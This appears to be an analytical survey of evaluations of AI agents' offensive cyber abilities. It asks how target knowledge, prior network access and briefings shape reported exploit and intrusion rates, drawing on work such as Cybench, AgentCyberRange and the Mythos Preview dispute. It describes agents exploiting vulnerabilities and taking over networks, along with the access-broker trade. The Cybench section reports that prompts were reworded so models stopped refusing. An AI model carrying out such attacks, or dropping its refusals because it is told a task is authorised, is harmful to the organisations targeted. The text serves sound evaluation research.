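*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited far more vulnerabilities when it was given their public descriptions. The test used 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some systems have not yet patched. All were in software that the researchers could run in a sandbox, such as website plugins. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) with the descriptions and one (7%) without them. Nine other models failed on all 15 even with the descriptions.

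These figures count a flaw as exploited if any of five attempts worked. A single attempt with a description succeeded only 40% of the time. Without descriptions, the agent identified five of the 15 flaws and exploited only one of those five. Trouble finding the flaws is enough to explain most of the drop. If the agent identified each of the five in only one attempt, a 40% success rate would produce about two exploits, which is close to the one observed, so the result is weak evidence that the descriptions also helped with exploitation.

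The agent also didn't search for long. It averaged 21 actions without the descriptions and 24 with them, even though the task was much harder without them. Fang and colleagues suspected this was partly because the model could handle only a limited amount of text, and they expected better planning to help. The 7% applies to one early agent, so it isn't a lasting estimate of how well AI can find flaws.

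Within weeks of the paper's publication, Rohlf (2024) disputed its conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf stressed that the agent could search the web, and noted that the researchers had not released their prompts, their code or the model's outputs. The researchers had offered the prompt on request. The agent might have found somebody else's exploit online instead of working one out. The researchers could show that memory didn't explain their result, because the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. But that doesn't rule out copying from the web, which outsiders couldn't check for without the outputs.

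Rohlf makes a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 could devise exploits by itself, but it weakens the claim about threats less, since criminals can use search engines too. Web search also doesn't explain the drop from 87% to 7%, because the agent apparently had it in both conditions, and a search engine is little help to an attacker who doesn't yet know what to search for.

### Benchmarks that reveal different amounts

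*CyberGym* (2025), the benchmark of known flaws in open-source programs, sets its difficulty by how much the agent knows about the target. At the hardest of four levels, the agent has the source code and must find a flaw itself. The main task, level 1, adds a written description of the flaw. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) explains that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution: the signature of the crash that the flaw causes, and the fix.

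That paper chose level 1 as the most realistic because it resembles the work of a developer who has a bug report and must reproduce the problem. Level 1 also suits studies of attackers who have read a public warning, but not of attackers who look for unknown flaws. Publishers rarely give the level with headline scores. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Unless a publisher names another level, it is safest to assume that the agent had a description of each flaw. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which the agent must find the flaw without a description, produce an input that triggers it and write a patch.

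In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure finding flaws and exploiting them separately. They built 70 web systems, each with one known flaw. The agent first had to name the flaw. If it failed, the researchers told it the answer and let it attempt the exploit, so they could still test whether it could exploit a flaw it hadn't identified. They ran every trial with and without a library of templates showing how to demonstrate known flaws. The table gives the results for five open-source agents, all using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as percentages of a 50-system subset.

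| Agent | Named the flaw, no library | Exploited it, no library | Named the flaw, with library | Exploited it, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hexstrike-AI | 54 | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 58 | 58 | 86 | 80 |
| RedAmon | 56 | 58 | 86 | 74 |
| Deceptioon | 48 | 48 | 88 | 70 |
| NeuroSploit | 52 | 54 | 84 | 62 |

Yu and colleagues' conclusion that agents are much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them rests on an unequal comparison. The success rate of up to 90% for exploiting flaws comes from a trial with the library, while the rate of about 50% for finding them comes from trials without it. The gap mostly disappears under equal conditions. Without the library, four of the five agents named and exploited flaws at almost the same rate, and with it, four of the five were better at naming them.

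The library made the larger difference, and what that implies depends on its contents. Any attacker could compile general notes on public flaws. But the researchers prepared this material alongside the test systems, so it may have suited those systems better than a criminal's notes would, and come close to giving the agents the answers.

### One weak target among many

In late 2025, Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compared a narrow target with a broad one. The two security firms built ten websites with flaws based on real incidents and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them. When told to attack one named site, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges, each for less than $10 per success. The testers then asked the agents to look for flaws anywhere in the domain that hosted all the sites. The agents solved fewer challenges,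 and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped from site to site and often dropped promising leads, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

This is evidence that naming the target helps, but only modestly. Even in the broad test, a success cost no more than about $10, which would hardly deter a criminal. The study omits how many challenges the agents solved in that test. The agents were also still looking for flags, so they could tell when they had succeeded. The testers observed that agents without such a signal reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones.

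Partial knowledge of the target may even hinder an agent. In a real investigation, Wiz Research and Irregular gave an agent three web directories found in an initial scan and asked it to work out how an intruder had got in. It spent an hour and about 500 tool calls on those directories without success. A human investigator searched more widely and found the entry point in about five minutes. The firms blame the agent's tendency to search only where its starting information points. That is plausible, but they report no run without the hints for comparison, and the investigator had already watched the agent fail.

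Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) criticise hacking puzzles for an "assumption of guilt", meaning that the agent has to exploit a particular machine that the designers have made vulnerable. Their benchmark, *PACEbench*, mixes vulnerable machines with fully patched ones running ordinary applications, and the agent isn't told how many are vulnerable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven models tested, scored 41% on single vulnerable machines and 26% on the mixed networks. GPT-5 mini scored 35% and 26%.

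The two sets of tasks contain different flaws, so the harmless machines may not explain the whole difference. Liu and colleagues also describe a flaw that several models exploited on its own but none exploited in a larger network. However, they label that network as part of a group in which every machine is vulnerable. If the label is right, the models failed because they had too many targets, not because of harmless machines. The models are also old, and the paper's conclusion that AI did not yet pose a general threat in cyberattacks no longer holds.

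Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, withheld more information. They criticize other tests for providing software versions, hints about where to enter or even the route of the attack. They gave their agent the address of one server and the goal of taking control of it. They built 300 servers from 30 public flaws, and each server ran one vulnerable service alongside either one or three secure ones. Each of 19 models had three tries per server, with a limit of about 40 steps or 40 minutes.

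Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. The extra secure services made little difference. Average success across the 19 models fell from about 39% with one secure service to 36% with three. This result differs from PACEbench's, but the tasks were also very different and many of the models were newer. Telling four services apart on one server is easier than searching several machines that run complicated applications.

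The agent also had less to discover on these servers than the phrase "only the IP address" suggests, because it had Metasploit, a standard toolkit with a library of ready-made exploits that it could search by product name. In many cases it needed only to recognise the vulnerable service, choose the right exploit and configure it. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded this way against a flaw that became public after its training data ended. The most common reason for failure (46% of failures) was inadequate tools, for example when the toolkit had no exploit for the flaw.

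So the agent knew nothing specific about the server but had plenty of general knowledge, some from its training and some from the toolkit. This is realistic, because criminals can download the same toolkit. The result is good evidence that an agent can find and attack neglected servers without being told what is wrong with them. It isn't evidence that the agent can discover new flaws, and it is only weak evidence about well-maintained servers, because every server in the test had a way in. The newer GPT-5.5 solved only 16.1% of the web application tasks in *AgentCyberRange*, a more demanding benchmark.

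### What the model remembers

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks or their solutions. It is common in security because players publish solutions to hacking puzzles, researchers publish explanations of the flaws they find, and open-source projects keep a public record of every fix. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), which tests agents on three well-known practice machines, warns that all three have public walkthroughs, so solving one doesn't prove that the agent reasoned its way to the answer. Reading the transcripts helps but can't rule out contamination, because a model may follow a remembered route without saying so.

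The usual remedy is to use material that is newer than the model. *MazeRunner* (2026) uses only targets published after the training cutoff of every model it compares. *ZeroDayBench* tests whether agents can find and patch 22 new flaws, which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet do on their own. The tasks in such tests are sure to be new only to models trained before the tasks were published, so designers have to keep replacing them.

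OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench because memory might have inflated Astra's perfect score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the second version contains 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, down from 100% on the original, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5%.

Memory may not explain all of the 61-point gap, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI says that some of them may not be fully exploitable under the test's conditions, so 100% may be out of reach for any model. Sol's 5.5% also understates its ability, because the test cut off its attempts after 300 turns. With fewer limits it scored 11.5%. A better test of memory's effect would compare equally difficult flaws from before and after the end of the training data. Fang and colleagues' results allow a crude version of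 this comparison. GPT-4 exploited all four of the older flaws and nine of the 11 newer ones, but four is too few to show whether memory helped.

The second version shows that a perfect score on the original benchmark doesn't mean Astra can exploit any browser flaw. It also shows that the improvement over Sol isn't just better recall, since Astra did more than three times as well on flaws that neither model could have remembered. However, the second version removes only remembered knowledge, because OpenAI still told the model which flaw to exploit. Astra did find and use two previously unknown flaws during the test, which suggests that it didn't always depend on the one it was supposed to use.

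Contamination also matters less for some threats than for others. It invalidates a claim about new flaws, but if a model has memorised how to exploit an old flaw, an attacker can still use it against any system whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview

The argument about target knowledge became public in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) showcases a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems with public source code. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, Anthropic gave the model the source code in an isolated container and a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security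 vulnerability in this program." Anthropic did not tell the model where the flaw was or what kind to look for.

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and fixing flaws, replied that much cheaper models could do a good part of this work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, took the function that contained each flaw, added some context about the surrounding program and asked small models to assess it. All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully and another came close, but the other six mostly failed to identify it. Fort said plainly that the tests did not require the models to search a whole program, but other people often left that out when they cited the results.

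After a reader noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in code FreeBSD had fixed, Fort ran a follow-up test of six models, three times each on the original and fixed versions. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original code and in 12 of 18 on the fixed code. A report was therefore only one and a half times as likely when the flaw was present, which makes it very weak evidence of a flaw. If the same rate held across a program with 10,000 functions, the models would raise thousands of false alarms for each real flaw. The rate for ordinary code is probably lower, since the fixed function still looks much like the flawed one, but anyone searching for flaws would need to know it before relying on these models.

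Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing had helped. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file containing one of the two flaws or just the relevant function, and ran each test eight times. The results were clearest for the two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They reported the right flaw as their main finding and correctly explained a substantial part of it in 2 of 32 runs with the whole file and in 30 of 32 with only the function.

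Even the whole-file test helped the models a great deal by picking out the right file, because FreeBSD's core has about 35,000. Semgrep also asked the models to "find the vulnerability", which implies that there is one. The experiment supports the reply that the hard part is finding where to look, at least for these two flaws and a simple prompt. But the two strongest models found the FreeBSD flaw when given only the function, so Semgrep's summary that no model finds the flaws "without extremely revealing hints" is too strong, although one could call the choice of function a revealing hint.

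The cost of a search shows the same problem. In a forum thread, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter quoted Anthropic's account of its work on OpenBSD. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic warned that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The full search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings.

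AISLE then tried the search without hindsight. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file to a cheap model, asks it to find flaws and has it review its own findings several times. On the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed version in only one of 18, a far better ratio than before. The test counted only reports of that particular flaw, so the program may still have raised other false alarms in the fixed file.

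Fort also ran the program on the whole core of FreeBSD. After ten hours it had produced hundreds of possible flaws that passed its own review. Fort used coding assistants to help check the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. Several were real and previously unreported. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one, and the security team was investigating another that appeared to be 26 years old. Running all the models that weekend cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent checking the results.

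That scan is much better evidence for AISLE's case than the isolated functions were, because nobody told the program where to look. But the designers tuned the prompts for the general class of flaw that includes the FreeBSD one, and they did so after Anthropic had announced that flaw. They don't claim to have rediscovered the harder OpenBSD flaw, and Fort expects the program to miss most complicated logic errors. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later reported that the company's system had found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic finished its scan. That shows that Anthropic's search missed some flaws, but not that the two systems are equally good.

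Fort reasonably points out that Anthropic's procedure also narrowed the search, since Claude first ranked each file by how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. Narrowing is legitimate when the system does it without knowing the answer, as Anthropic's ranking and AISLE's later program both did, because an attacker can use the same method. But it is misleading to have a person who already knows the answer pick out the right function, since an attacker couldn't do that unless the flaw was already public.

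The dispute also covered only part of what Mythos Preview could do. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic say they worried most about the model turning flaws into exploits and combining them into complete attacks. AISLE asked its small models to reason about exploitation, but didn't have them build and run a working exploit. Although its results give defenders good reason to use cheap models to search for flaws, they don't show that an attacker with such a model could do what Mythos Preview did.

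### Open-source code, new flaws and insiders

Giving an agent the source code of an open-source program gives it no advantage over a real attacker, who can read the same code. Most of the targets in the Mythos dispute were open-source. An outsider may still not know which version a particular organisation runs or how it has set it up. For private software, having the code can be a real advantage. The essay on Mythos Preview cites the testing firm XBOW, which found the model especially strong at spotting possible flaws when it had the source code.

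Keeping source code secret protects commercial software less than it used to. Anyone who buys a program can try to reconstruct its logic from their copy, a slow job that once needed specialists. On SRE-Bench, which measures this skill, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88% of the tasks at the first attempt and Sol 56%. If these results carry over to commercial products, withholding source code from the agent will make less and less difference in tests of programs that attackers can obtain, though it will still matter for software that runs only on its owner's servers.

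Giving the agent a full description of the flaw is realistic if the test represents attacks on newly published flaws. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can read the announcement and study the patch, which often shows them exactly where the flaw is. CyberGym's easiest level, which includes the patch, therefore matches this threat more closely than its hardest level does. Attackers still have to find a victim who hasn't installed the fix, so a fair test would give the agent the description but not the name of the vulnerable machine. It should also specify how long after the announcement the attack is meant to happen. In the first days, the standard toolkits may not yet contain an exploit, so a test like Luo and colleagues', which provides one, would better represent an attack some weeks or months later.

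Insiders know a great deal about a target, but not necessarily what a test reveals to the agent. An employee may know where a company keeps its valuable data, which systems it neglects and how its internal software works. A test can fairly imitate that employee, or a thief who has copied the files, by giving the agent the network diagram and internal documents, but not by telling it about a flaw that nobody at the company has noticed. Some insiders do know about flaws, such as a developer who has seen the list of unfixed bugs.

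## Where the agent starts: access given in advance

Prior access is the network position, accounts or privileges that an agent has when a test begins. It determines which stages of an attack the test can measure. Prior access is a separate advantage from inside knowledge, though an insider usually has both a working account and inside knowledge.

### From the open internet to an administrator's account

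| The agent starts | It still has to | Who might start there |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the network | Get in through something exposed to the internet, or by deceiving someone | Anyone |
| Able to reach internal services, but without an account | Obtain a first account or machine | A visitor or contractor who can connect a device |
| With an ordinary user's account | Gain higher privileges and reach other systems | An employee, or someone who has stolen or bought a password |
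| In control of one machine | Much the same, but with a place inside to work from | Someone who has bought a foothold, or whose malware an employee has opened |
| With high privileges | Find what is valuable and steal or damage it | A dishonest administrator, or an intruder late in an attack |

The order is only approximate. An ordinary account may give access to thousands of confidential documents, while control of one machine in an isolated part of the network may give no further access.

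An agent can be given information about a network without being given an account on it. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, placed an agent on the internal network of a simulated company and gave it a list of likely usernames, such as an attacker could compile from public sources, but no password. Gaining access to a first account was therefore part of the test.

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (Dos Santos, 2026) describes a later test on the same practice network that skipped that step by giving the agent an ordinary employee's account. Using Claude Opus 4.8, the agent took over all three of the network's domains (groups of accounts and machines that share an administrator) in 134 minutes. Dos Santos was testing his own tool on a deliberately vulnerable network, so the time is weak evidence of how long the agent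 would need at a well-run company.

Both papers call their design "assumed breach", although one agent had to obtain an account and the other was given one, so readers can't tell from the label alone where the agent started. They also can't work out how much the account helped by comparing the two results, because the models and scaffolds also differed. Measuring that would require testing the same agent on the same network with and without the account. Even the testers may be wrong about the starting point, as in AISI's Zero Energy test, where a setup error gave the models extra access.

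### How real intrusions begin

Giving an agent access in advance saves testers' time. It also matches many real attacks, particularly ransomware, as Happe and Cito point out. If criminals can buy or steal a foothold, it is worth measuring separately what an agent can do with one, even if the agent could never have gained it itself.

Figures on real breaches only partly support this argument. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen credentials as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual report. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that only 13% of breaches began with credential abuse. An assumed-breach test therefore leaves out a common and growing method of breaking in, and one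 at which AI agents have improved quickly.

The 13% figure understates the role of stolen passwords because it counts only the first recorded step. Passwork, which sells password-management software, points out that credential abuse appears at some stage in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data. An intruder who gets in through a flaw may well use someone's password next, and a test that starts with the agent already inside can cover that step.

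*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Mandiant, a security firm that investigates breaches for its clients, gives a similar figure for exploitation. In 2025, exploits began 32% of intrusions, and voice phishing, in which the attacker talks someone into giving access, began 11%. Another 10% began with "prior compromise", meaning that somebody else had already broken in. SecurityWeek reports that stolen credentials accounted for 9%. So in roughly a fifth of these intrusions, the attacker began with a foothold or a working password from an earlier theft.

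Prior compromise was the most common way in for ransomware, at 30% of cases, twice its share in 2024. The argument for giving the agent access in advance is therefore much stronger for ransomware than for intrusions in general, though most ransomware cases still began some other way.

These figures have two limits as a guide to AI attacks. They describe intrusions that succeeded, so the 31% doesn't measure how often attempts to exploit a flaw work. The data also predate the latest frontier models, as Verizon notes. The incidents date from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). If agents have since made exploitation easier, its share may have grown further.

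### The trade in stolen access

Initial access brokers are criminals who gain footholds and sell them. Mandiant (2026) describes groups that break into many organisations by whatever means work at scale, then sell the access or pass it on. According to ZeroFox, several ransomware groups, including Akira and Conti, have bought access instead of breaking in themselves.

Access to a network costs little compared with what a ransomware gang hopes to earn from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* describes a study by the security firm Rapid7, which covered three criminal forums in the second half of 2024. About 39% of sales fell between $500 and $1,000, and the average base price was just over $2,700. Some buyers would therefore pay more for access than for running the agent. According to Rapid7's *Compromise for Sale*, more than 70% of the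 listings also included a user's privileges, so a test that gives the agent an ordinary account provides about what a buyer could expect. Giving the agent an administrator's account would need a separate justification.

Supply is harder to judge than price. In a more recent six-month period, Rapid7 counted 530 sale threads across five forums. The organisations whose access was for sale had an average revenue of $3.242 billion, but that figure comes from the sellers, who have reason to exaggerate, and a few very large companies could account for much of it. ZeroFox saw fewer public listings in early 2026 than a year earlier and thinks the valuable access has probably moved to private sales. The public count therefore probably understates the supply, but nobody outside the trade can say by how much.

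The speed of the trade also affects what a realistic test looks like. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That is too short to negotiate a sale, and SecurityWeek explains that the first group often delivers the second group's malware directly, without advertising the access. A criminal in such a partnership begins with software already running on a machine inside the network, which is a better start than a password.

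This seems to conflict with Rapid7's observation that brokers stay in a network to look for privileges that will raise the price, which gives defenders time to notice them. The two firms may have seen different parts of the trade. A broker who advertises on a forum has a reason to gain more privileges before selling, so defenders would have some time to react. They would have almost none if the broker works for a regular partner and doesn't have that reason.

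### What a free foothold hides

The main objection to assumed-breach tests of agents is that they remove a stage at which many attacks fail or somebody notices them.

The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports on two exercises in which testers from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gained domain-level control at both organisations. Security staff at one organisation detected and contained the initial intrusion, while staff at the other noticed nothing. A test that began with a foothold would have hidden this difference. However, catching the first intrusion didn't prevent the takeover, and two organisations are too few to show how often early detection helps.

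The objection is weaker for attackers who buy access. A broker who fails to break into 99 companies can still sell access to the hundredth, and the buyer doesn't have to deal with the failures. But the buyer may lose that access if the break-in left an alert that someone reads the next morning, or if the owner of a stolen password changes it. Access supplied by testers normally works, lasts as long as the test and has raised no suspicion, so it is probably better than much of what criminals buy.

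Testers can answer most of the objection by reporting separately how often the agent breaks in from outside and how often it takes over the network from a given foothold. But multiplying those rates won't reliably give the chance of a complete attack. The product could be too low because neglected networks tend to be weak at both stages, or too high because the machine the agent captures may be a worse starting point than the one testers would have chosen. Some runs therefore need to cover the whole attack from outside. In the assumed-breach runs, testers could also vary the starting machine, since an attacker who buys access can only choose from what is for sale.

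### AgentCyberRange: breaking in and spreading

*AgentCyberRange*, the open set of ranges from June 2026, scores the two stages in separate tracks. In the web track, an agent receives the address of one of the 15 applications and must find and exploit as many vulnerabilities as it can. Of the 110 vulnerabilities across the applications, 18 were unknown to the public when the researchers found them, 56 were already public, and the researchers added the other 36. The second track uses the eight company networks, which are divided into segments so that the agent can reach deeper machines only through ones it has already captured. The agent had up to 150 steps per application and 500 per network, with a two-hour limit for each.

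In the second track, which the paper calls "post-exploitation", the agent receives only the addresses of the entry points and has to break into the first machine itself. The track therefore tests a whole attack, although its name suggests an assumed-breach test, in which the agent begins with a foothold.

The table shows success rates without hints, as percentages. "Average" means the average of three attempts, and "any" counts a success in at least one of them.

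| Model | Web flaws, average | Web flaws, any | Networks, average | Networks, any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 26.4 | 15.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 20.9 | 13.0 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 19.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 8.2 | 15.5 | 11.4 | 19.5 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 8.2 | 5.7 | 12.2 |

The web score is the share of all known flaws that the agent exploited, but an intruder needs only one good way in, so the score doesn't show that agents are worse at breaking in than at spreading. Over its three attempts, GPT-5.5 exploited at least one flaw in 12 of the 15 applications. That figure is more relevant to an attacker but still imperfect, because some of the flaws only expose data or affect other users and wouldn't provide a foothold.

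The network scores appear to be percentages of roughly the 43 machines on the intended attack routes, not of all 156, so GPT-5.5's 31.7% doesn't mean that it captured a third of the network. Claude Opus 4.7's score excludes 12 runs in which it refused to continue for safety reasons.

In the web applications, agents mostly failed because they didn't explore far enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away from the starting page but only 11% of those six away. When the researchers told it which pages were vulnerable, its average doubled to 32.1%. Also telling it the type of each flaw raised the average only to 33.0%, so finding the right page was a larger obstacle for this agent than identifying the kind of flaw.

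In the networks, the best agents captured nearly everything in some ranges and never got past the entry point in others. They wasted many steps on machines with no useful weakness and often failed to use what they had captured. In one range, agents took over the company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically for the passwords that led to the next system. None of the six completed that attack, and neither did PentestGPT-V2, an agent built for penetration testing. In another range, GPT-5.5 got through three network segments and stopped only because it couldn't obtain the credentials for the last part of the route.

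A map of the internal network hardly helped, raising GPT-5.5's average from 31.7% to 32.5%, and four of the other five models did slightly worse with it. With the map, the models knew about machines that they still had no way to reach. When the researchers also described specific weaknesses, GPT-5.5's average rose to 46.3%, so even with this information it captured fewer than half of the machines on average.

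The tests don't include a version of these networks in which the agent starts in control of the entry machine. An agent that fails to break into that machine scores nothing for the machines behind it, even if it could have captured them all from inside. For those machines, the success rate once the agent is inside must therefore be at least as high as the reported rate, and it could be much higher. Tests that start the agent on the entry machine would measure the difference.

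*AgentCyberRange* tests only one way of breaking in. It leaves out phishing, attacks on cloud accounts, and attacks on the kind of Windows network that Happe and Cito used. Its scores therefore don't show how well an agent could carry out the intrusions in Mandiant's figures that began with a persuasive phone call. GPT-5.5 is also no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so its successors may get past the points where it stopped.

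### Threats that begin inside

An assumed-breach result is most relevant to ransomware crews that buy access. If an agent can take over a typical company network from an ordinary account, a crew with a few thousand dollars could plausibly try to do so too, provided it can get a model that will carry out the attack. The result doesn't show how many victims the crew could attack, because that depends partly on how much access is for sale. An agent that could also break in by itself would remove that limit.

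The design also suits tests of attacks by insiders and by thieves who use an employee's credentials. To test its own research platform, AISI gave an agent an ordinary researcher's access and told it to cross permission boundaries, reach other researchers' data or extract credentials. The test ran on a copy of the platform that held no real data, but the findings also applied to the live system. Starting with such access is not unusual in real intrusions. According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of Mandiant's figures, 16% of intrusions into cloud systems began with stolen credentials and 14% with insiders.

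An insider, however, may not need to take over any machines. Someone who wants to copy a customer database may already have permission to read it, and a test that counts captured machines would miss that harm. How long an agent can stay hidden also matters. In Mandiant's investigations, espionage cases and cases of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities both went undetected for a median of 122 days. An agent that takes over a practice network in two hours hasn't shown that it could avoid detection for that long.

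Assumed-breach results leave more unanswered when the attacker must get into one specific organisation. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files can't switch to another victim whose access is for sale. Kutscher reports that espionage groups often occupy network equipment such as routers, which security software seldom monitors, and can collect passwords and data there without moving deeper into the network. Getting into that equipment may be most of their attack, and a test that starts from an office computer doesn't measure that step.

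## What the agent is told to do, and who helps it

Two agents can start with the same access to and knowledge of a target and still get very different results, because one has clearer instructions or more help. The instructions, or briefing, can have four parts. The first is a goal, which may be as narrow as retrieving one flag or as broad as finding every weakness in a website. The second is a plan or hints for reaching it. The third is a statement that the exercise is authorised, with limits on what the agent may do. The fourth is a signal that the agent has succeeded, or of how close it has come.

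Besides its instructions, the agent can get help from its scaffold, from people who step in while it works, and from being given more attempts or a larger budget of time or tokens. Testers can also switch off the safeguards that normally stop a model from assisting an attack.

### Guided tasks in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a plan by dividing each of its 40 hacking puzzles into a sequence of questions. In one puzzle, the agent first had to name the file that contained the account credentials, then the file with a flaw in the login check, and so on until it reached the flag. The questions also gave away facts about the target, since a question about exposed credentials implies that some exist.

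The guidance made surprisingly little difference overall. With one attempt per task, the eight models from 2024 solved an average of 9.7% of the tasks without it and 10.9% with it. Four models did better with guidance, three did worse and one did the same. The largest gain, by Llama 3.1 405B, was three tasks. Guidance helped some models with harder tasks. Without it, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with it GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes.

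The comparison also changed the agents' budgets. An unguided agent had 15 steps for the whole puzzle, while a guided one had five steps for each question. On a puzzle with five questions, the guided agent had 25 steps in total but only five for the final question, the one that counted. The experiment shows only that this kind of plan helped these models little under these limits.

The strongest models no longer need such help with Cybench, which they have saturated. Hints still help on harder targets, such as the web applications in *AgentCyberRange*, where telling GPT-5.5 which pages were vulnerable doubled its score.

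### Permission and safeguards

In early trials of Cybench, some models refused to take part on ethical grounds. Zhang and colleagues then rewrote the prompt to say that the agent was a security expert assessing a system as part of a challenge. After that, only two Claude models refused, and rarely. A hacking score can therefore reflect a model's willingness as well as its skill, as it did when Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 12 runs of *AgentCyberRange*.

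Any attacker can write a reassuring sentence in a prompt, whether or not it is true, so including one in the agent's briefing hardly makes a demonstration less realistic. Switching off the safeguards is the right choice for measuring what a model can do, but it makes the demonstration less realistic because a criminal with an ordinary account can't do the same.

### Knowing when it has worked

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gain from knowing that they are getting closer to a goal. Agents received the source code of real programs and had to find an input that would make the program take a particular hard-to-reach path. Finding a flaw often requires the same skill, though the task isn't itself an attack. The agents attempted the same 60 tasks with and without a tool that scored how close their latest input had come to the target path. The table gives the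 percentage of tasks solved with two general-purpose scaffolds, Claude Code and Terminus 2.

| Model | Claude Code, no signal | Claude Code, with signal | Terminus 2, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 55.0 | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.7 | 41.7 | 10.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 25.0 | 35.0 | not tested |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.3 | 35.0 | 20.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 8.3 | 35.0 | 3.7 |
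| GLM-5.1 | 1.7 | 23.3 | 1.7 |

In Claude Code, the signal raised the average from 19.3% to 36.4%. It helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 most, taking each from 5 tasks to 21, while Qwen3.8-Max went only from 30 to 33. Each agent tried each task only once, so a difference of a few tasks may be due to chance, but the overall effect is too large to be explained by chance.

Few attackers would have such a good signal, because the scoring tool compared each input with a route the researchers already knew. Attackers do get cruder feedback, such as whether a stolen password works or whether a program running on their own computer crashes.

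*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler signal, which told the model only whether its submitted answer was correct. The effect varied greatly across five non-cybersecurity benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points with the signal and nine without it. On three of the other four benchmarks, the signal made no significant difference to whether models eventually succeeded.

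The researchers, most of whom work at AISI, couldn't make the same comparison for hacking, because in all of its cyber runs AISI had told the models when they succeeded. This is a fair way to score a puzzle with a flag, but it doesn't show how well the same models would judge their own success. The agents that Wiz Research and Irregular tested reported more false findings when they had no flag to look for.

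### Open-ended goals

Penetration testers usually don't know in advance which flaws a system has, or how many. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test agents on this kind of work. The agent reports every flaw it can find in a target. A language model compares the reports with a list of known flaws, and a matching procedure counts repeated reports of the same flaw only once. Experts periodically review reports that match nothing on the list, because some describe real flaws that the experts had missed.

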